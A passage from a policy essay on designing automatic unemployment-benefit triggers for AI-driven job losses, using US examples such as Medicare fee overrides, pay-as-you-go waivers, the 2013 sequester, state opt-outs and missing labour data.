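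Comparing industries comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. The Burning Glass Institute presents this as AI making office careers harder to enter. But *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The national hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, so the new openings had not yet led to more hiring.

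### Would participation or wages do better?

Bores's participation signal could capture some of the people whom unemployment figures leave out. In November 2026 the share of adults working or looking for work fell to 61.8%, and Rainey reports that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. A participation trigger might have fired on those figures, depending on its threshold.

It might have been a false alarm. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points out that with almost no net immigration the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong" because, in his view, most people who want a job already have one. Labor force participation also falls as a population ages. A rise in productivity without job growth could also be a false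 alarm, since output per worker can grow while employment stays flat because there are no more workers to hire.

Wages help to separate the two explanations. If employers want fewer workers, both employment and pay should weaken, whereas a shortage of workers should reduce employment but push pay up. Hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so real pay fell, which fits weak demand better than a shortage. However, one year of national data is limited evidence, and high inflation can reduce real pay for reasons unrelated to hiring.

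A drafter could therefore join Bores's first two signals with "and" instead of "or", and limit the participation figure to people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are retired or studying. These changes would prevent many false alarms, but the age limit would exclude workers under 25, who need a separate indicator.

### A new programme, a repaired one or neither

Bores and Casar want a system in place before mass job losses begin. Bores argues that politicians will find it harder to act once workers have lost their jobs and a few companies hold the wealth. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a paper from Equitable Growth, also argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for doing nothing now.

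Evermore agrees about the urgency but wants Congress to repair ordinary unemployment insurance. She says the pandemic programmes rescued the economy, paying $850 billion to 53 million people, but that adding them to neglected state systems caused months of breakdowns, fraud and mistaken demands for repayment. She expects the same problems if Congress adds an AI programme to the current system. The Argument adds that nobody knows whose jobs AI will take. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Demand for radiologists is now higher than ever, so a subsidy for them would have gone to the wrong people.

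This is convincing for workers who lose a job, because a general programme can pay them whatever the cause. Such a programme does much less for people who have never had a job. Equitable Growth also supports repairing the system, but thinks that even a reformed one would fall short if AI restructured the labour market, because it was built for temporary unemployment. One reader of The Argument objected that paying benefits for six months and requiring weekly job applications makes little sense if AI has taken the jobs.

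The American Enterprise Institute opposes new programmes altogether. Its New York Post op-ed, *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), notes that unemployment is low and the scale of AI job losses is unknown. It mainly criticises Wyden's plan to revive a version of PUA, under which 36% of payments were improper. The institute would instead merge 70 smaller safety-net programmes into a grant that states could spend on retraining, relocation or other needs.

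The fraud figures are a serious objection to PUA, but not to triggers in general, since Congress created PUA in a hurry and without one. The proposed grant's weakness is that it is capped, so it would not grow when unemployment did. It would be worth a little over $115 billion a year, money that already pays for other help.

People whom employers never hired are harder to help because they have no recent employer who can confirm their earnings, and that missing record is part of what made PUA easy to defraud. A public job avoids much of this problem because the person has to turn up and work. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, joined Casar in announcing the bill and argues for full employment over cash payments. But jobs take longer to organise than payments, and under the bill states, cities and charities would first have to compete for grants.

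GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends stronger unemployment insurance and policies that can expand as AI's effects grow. Congress could start with a trigger for benefits based on overall unemployment, and offer public jobs when the share of people in their early twenties who are neither working nor studying stays high for a year. Neither trigger would require proof that AI is the cause. The monthly household survey already reports results by age, but Monroe notes that fewer people now answer it, so the figure for such a small group would have to be averaged over a long period to be reliable.

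## Who can stop a trigger: waivers, opt-outs and control of the data

If Congress adopted one of the proposed triggers for AI job losses, a later Congress could still cancel it the week before it fired. An automatic measure takes effect without further action, but people can still stop it. Legislators can pass another law, states can decline an optional test, and a government that stops collecting data can leave no figure to compare with the threshold.

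Congress passed 17 laws to stop one formula from cutting doctors' pay, and it has never let the cuts required by a 2010 budget law take effect. But in March 2013, automatic cuts of about $85 billion began because the two parties could not agree on a replacement.

### Seventeen laws to protect doctors' pay

In 1997 Congress set spending targets for doctors' services under Medicare. If spending exceeded the targets, a formula would cut doctors' fees in later years until Medicare had recovered the excess. Spending stayed within the targets at first, then exceeded them, and in 2002 fees fell by 4.8%.

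No later cut took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 that overrode the formula, some for as little as a month. Three overrides expired in 2010 before Congress passed the next one. Two of these gaps needed no correction because Medicare must wait about two weeks before paying an electronic claim. The third lasted almost four weeks, and Congress made the next override retroactive.

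The overrides made the next cut larger. The original law limited any reduction to 7% a year, but the excess grew so large that recovering it at that rate would have taken more than ten years. From 2006 Congress wrote into each override that later fees should be calculated as if the override had never existed, so the whole accumulated cut would take effect when the override expired. In January 2012 the cut would have been 27.4%, which would have taken five years at 7% a year, and few legislators would allow so large a cut at once.

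Repealing Medicare's formula for doctors' fees looked expensive because the Congressional Budget Office had to assume that the scheduled fee cuts would happen. In July 2012 it estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273.3 billion. After doctors' services turned out cheaper than forecast, the estimate fell to $138 billion, and Congress repealed the formula in April 2015. The same accounting makes automatic unemployment benefits look expensive.

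CRFB (2015), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, agrees that the formula failed as a way to set pay but credits it with forcing Congress to find savings. It calculates that Congress offset 98% of the cost of the overrides after 2004 and reduced deficits by $165 billion. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, because Congress did not offset every override and each of these laws also contained other new spending. The formula may well have worked as a recurring deadline, but doctors and patients faced the threat of a large cut each time.

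### A budget trigger that has never fired

In 2010, Congress revived in a new form the 1990s budget rule that it had disabled by resetting the rule's running tally. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, the President's budget office keeps two scorecards of how new tax and benefit laws affect the deficit, one averaged over five years and one over ten. If a tax cut adds $500 billion to deficits over five years and $800 billion over ten, the office records $100 billion a year on the first scorecard and $80 billion a year on the second. If nothing offsets these amounts by the end of the session, the President must cancel $100 billion of spending, the larger of the two.

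No President has ever had to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 whose effects Congress kept off the scorecards in whole or in part, sometimes by calling the spending an emergency. Five more laws erased balances already on the scorecards. Together, these laws removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard and $17.07 trillion from the ten-year one. The two totals overlap because both scorecards track the same laws.

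The latest waiver followed the large tax law of July 2025. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) that the law would require $415 billion of cuts in 2026. Medicare could lose at most 4%, or $45 billion. Social Security and programmes for people on low incomes were exempt, which left about $120 billion of other spending to cancel. Even if the President had cancelled all of it, the cuts would have fallen $250 billion short of the requirement.

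In November 2025, Congress used one sentence in the law that ended a long government shutdown to set every pay-as-you-go balance to zero. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), this removed $529 billion a year from the five-year scorecard and $444 billion a year from the ten-year one.

The rule might still discourage legislators from proposing some expensive laws, an effect the scorecards would not show. But a legislator who knows that Congress will erase the balance has little reason to fear it. The two most recent resets account for more than 99% of the total that such resets have erased from the five-year scorecard.

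### Why the 2013 cuts went through

The 2013 cuts were triggered by Congress's failure to enact savings. In August 2011 Congress created a committee of its own members to propose them. If Congress did not enact a proposal worth at least $1.2 trillion by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts, known as a "sequester", would begin a year later. Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the 1985 law that first used such cuts, had said their purpose was to have "the threat of the sequester force compromise and action" (Congressional Research Service, *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process*, 2025).

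The committee's deadline passed without a law. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and on 28 February 2013 the Senate voted on two replacements. DW's *US 'sequester' looms large* reports that Republicans would have let the President choose what to cut, while Democrats wanted to raise taxes on high earners. The Republican bill got 38 votes and the Democratic one 51, short of the 60 each needed, and the cuts began the next day.

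| Trigger | Who stood to lose | What Congress needed to stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare fee formula | Doctors who treated Medicare patients | Votes for another delay, often with savings elsewhere | One cut, then 17 overrides |
| 2010 pay-as-you-go law | Medicare and a limited group of other programmes | A clause in a law that was passing anyway | No cuts |
| 2011 law | The armed forces and most federal agencies, with half the 2013 cuts each | Agreement on what to do instead | Cuts from March 2013 |

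In 2013 each party wanted to replace the cuts with a plan that the other rejected, and enough senators preferred the cuts to the other side's plan. In 2025 senators could erase the balance without agreeing on a replacement. The 60-vote requirement does not explain the difference, because the funding law that contained the 2025 waiver also needed 60 votes.

The cuts also spared many of the largest groups of voters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) notes that Social Security and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, were exempt and that Medicare could lose no more than 2%. Regular unemployment benefits, which supported people who had just lost their jobs, were also exempt, but the long-term unemployed lost money because Extended Benefits (EB) and the emergency programme of the time were cut.

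Air travellers got relief from the cuts within a week. On 21 April the aviation agency began making air traffic controllers take one unpaid day off every two weeks, which delayed about 3 to 4% of flights. Four days later the Senate unanimously passed a bill letting the agency move up to $253 million from airport grants and other accounts, and the House then passed it by 361 votes to 41. The agency ended the unpaid days on 27 April, before the President had signed the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)*. In September the Service still listed extended unemployment benefits among the programmes subject to the cuts.

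Congress later raised the spending limits for the armed forces and other agencies in four budget deals between 2013 and 2019. Each deal also extended the automatic cuts to Medicare and other benefit programmes, because cuts in distant years count as savings in the official estimates. These cuts were supposed to end in 2021 and now run until 2032. Legislators can easily postpone an end date when each extension helps to pay for something they want immediately.

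### States that adopt a trigger only while it is free

States can also stop a trigger less visibly under EB by not adopting the tests based on the total unemployment rate (TUR), which are optional. A state normally pays half the cost of EB from taxes on its employers. If 50,000 people each collected 13 weeks of benefits at $307, the average weekly benefit in mid-2013, the total would be about $200 million, and the state would pay about $100 million of it.

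From 2009 to 2013 Congress paid the whole cost, and many states adopted the TUR tests. The Congressional Research Service found that 11 states had the tests in permanent law by October 2013. Another 28, counting the District of Columbia, had them only for as long as the federal government paid in full. Arizona, Florida, Maryland and West Virginia were among the 28. By December 2020 their laws no longer contained the tests, so all four were without EB despite high unemployment.

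The pattern repeated during the pandemic. Thirteen states adopted TUR tests that expired when full federal funding ended in September 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Waiting for Congress to pay makes financial sense for a state, but its legislature then has to act again in each recession, which an automatic trigger is supposed to avoid.

A state can also shorten EB without changing the trigger criteria, because the length of EB depends on the length of regular benefits. In 2011, Michigan, Missouri and South Carolina cut regular benefits from 26 weeks to 20, which reduced their EB from 13 weeks to 10, or from 20 to 16 when unemployment was very high. The most a newly unemployed person there could receive from the two programmes together fell from 46 weeks to 36.

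Some states have opted out even when the federal government paid almost all the cost. In 2013 North Carolina cut its weekly benefits, knowing that this would disqualify it from federal emergency benefits. Its residents lost those benefits, which were fully federal, at the end of June, six months before residents of other states. In 2021, beginning on 12 June, 26 states withdrew from at least one of the federal pandemic programmes before they were due to end in early September. Most of the governors argued that the payments discouraged people from taking jobs. The states could withdraw because they ran the programmes under agreements that either side could end with 30 days' notice. Judges in Indiana and Maryland ordered those states to keep paying for the time being.

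Full federal funding would therefore persuade many states, but not all, to keep the TUR tests. The 2025 bill from Senators Wyden and Bennet combines full funding with tests that apply in every state. This takes a choice away from states, which know their own labour markets, and critics can fairly object to that. But states have mostly chosen according to who pays, and their unemployed people need help just as much when Congress has not yet offered to cover the cost.

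### Who may certify the condition

The US Constitution also limits who can act as the certifying body. A tariff law of 1890 exempted sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods from duty. If a country that exported them charged duties on American goods that the President considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption, and duties set in the law would apply. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Supreme Court rejected importers' argument that this gave Congress's power to make laws to the President, because Congress had fixed both the condition and the duties and the President only determined whether the condition held. Two justices thought that deciding what was "unreasonable" went further than finding a fact. An unemployment threshold leaves an official much less room for judgement than the 1890 test did.

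*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned the deficit law that Gramm had co-written. The law set yearly limits on the deficit and had the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, determine the cuts needed to meet them. The President then had to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove, as it can the Comptroller General, may not carry out a law in this way. Congress then voted the first year's cuts into law itself, and in 1987 it gave the calculation to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the President.

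GAO can still check the result. After the 2013 cuts, it examined the budget office's calculations and the President's order and concluded that both met the law's requirements. Such an audit can reveal errors, but only after the order has taken effect.

The ruling keeps Congress from controlling the official who carries out a trigger, but that official may then answer to a President who also cares about the outcome. The dispute over the 2025 tax law shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with a baseline in which earlier tax cuts expired. The Office of Management and Budget used the baseline that the 2010 act requires, but argued that a better one would treat those tax cuts as permanent and show the law saving $1.4 trillion. With that alternative baseline, the five-year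 scorecard would have recorded a saving of $15 billion a year, and no waiver would have been needed for the law.

### When the number is missing or distrusted

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate, is part of the Department of Labor. On 1 August 2025, after a weak jobs report for July, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence.

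Two months later the government shut down for 43 days, and the staff who conduct the household survey were sent home. The survey asks people what they were doing in a particular week, and the department concluded that it could not ask them afterwards. It published no unemployment rate for October, the first time it had missed a month, The Washington Times (2025) reported. It could still collect October's payroll figures, because employers keep records. McEntarfer herself rejected suspicion about the gap, writing "No conspiracy here, folks" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025).

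The gap didn't interrupt anyone's extended benefits because no state was paying them at the time, but it could have mattered in a recession. The TUR is a three-month average, so one missing month affects three averages in a row. Suppose the threshold is 6.5%, and a state's unemployment rate was 6.3% in September and 6.7% in November.

| Rule for the missing October figure | September–November average | Does the trigger fire? |
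|---|---|---|
| Average the two months that exist | 6.50% | Yes |
| Use September's figure again | 6.43% | No |
| Wait for three published months in a row | None | Not before January's figure comes out in February |

All three rules are reasonable, but the drafter has to pick one in advance. Otherwise an official has to choose after seeing the result under each. The missing month also leaves a gap in the look-backs of late 2026 and late 2027. EB handles this better than most designs would, because a state can compare its TUR with either of the two previous years and so use the one with complete data.

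Consumer prices for October 2025 are missing too, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics said it could not give users specific guidance on how to deal with the gap. The Treasury's terms for inflation-linked US government bonds already included a rule for this. If a month's price index is missing, the Treasury extends the last published one at its average monthly growth over the previous year. The index was 324.800 in September 2025 and 315.301 a year earlier, so the substitute for October was 324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12), or 325.604. Investors could calculate it themselves, and nobody in the government had any discretion over it.

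Carrying forward a recent trend works better for prices, which usually change slowly, than for unemployment, which can jump within a month. In early 2020, this method would have missed the rise in unemployment caused by the pandemic. When the unemployment rate is missing, a better substitute is a second indicator from another source, such as benefit claims. State agencies have to process claims even when federal surveys stop, so a sharp rise in claims could serve as the trigger until the survey resumes.

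If there is no second indicator, the drafter must decide whether the measure stays as it is, starts or ends, based on which error does more harm. Ending benefits in a slump because of a gap in the data would hurt people who cannot find work, so payments should continue until a published figure shows that the exit condition is met. A curfew restricts everyone, so it should lapse after a short, fixed time without new data. In both cases, the government should not be able to get the result it prefers by failing to publish the number.

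Distrust is harder to handle because a figure exists and may be accurate. McEntarfer's dismissal does not show that anyone altered the unemployment rate, but her successors know that they can be dismissed after a disappointing report. If the rate then fell just below a threshold, people who lost benefits would have reason to doubt it. Congress could forbid dismissal without good cause, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

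The government publishes anonymised answers from the household survey, so outsiders can recalculate the national rate and catch a false total. But recalculating the rate would not reveal a change in whom the survey reaches or how interviewers ask the questions. Outsiders could not recalculate the growth test in the World Bank's pandemic bonds.

A law could require the unemployment rate to be checked against an independent source. For example, if the rate fell below the exit threshold while benefit claims were rising, payments could continue for up to three months and GAO would have to publish an explanation. *Bowsher* bars GAO from ordering the cuts in a budget law, but not from reporting on a number. The delay would cost money whenever the two sources diverged for innocent reasons, such as a change in state benefit rules, so it needs a time limit.
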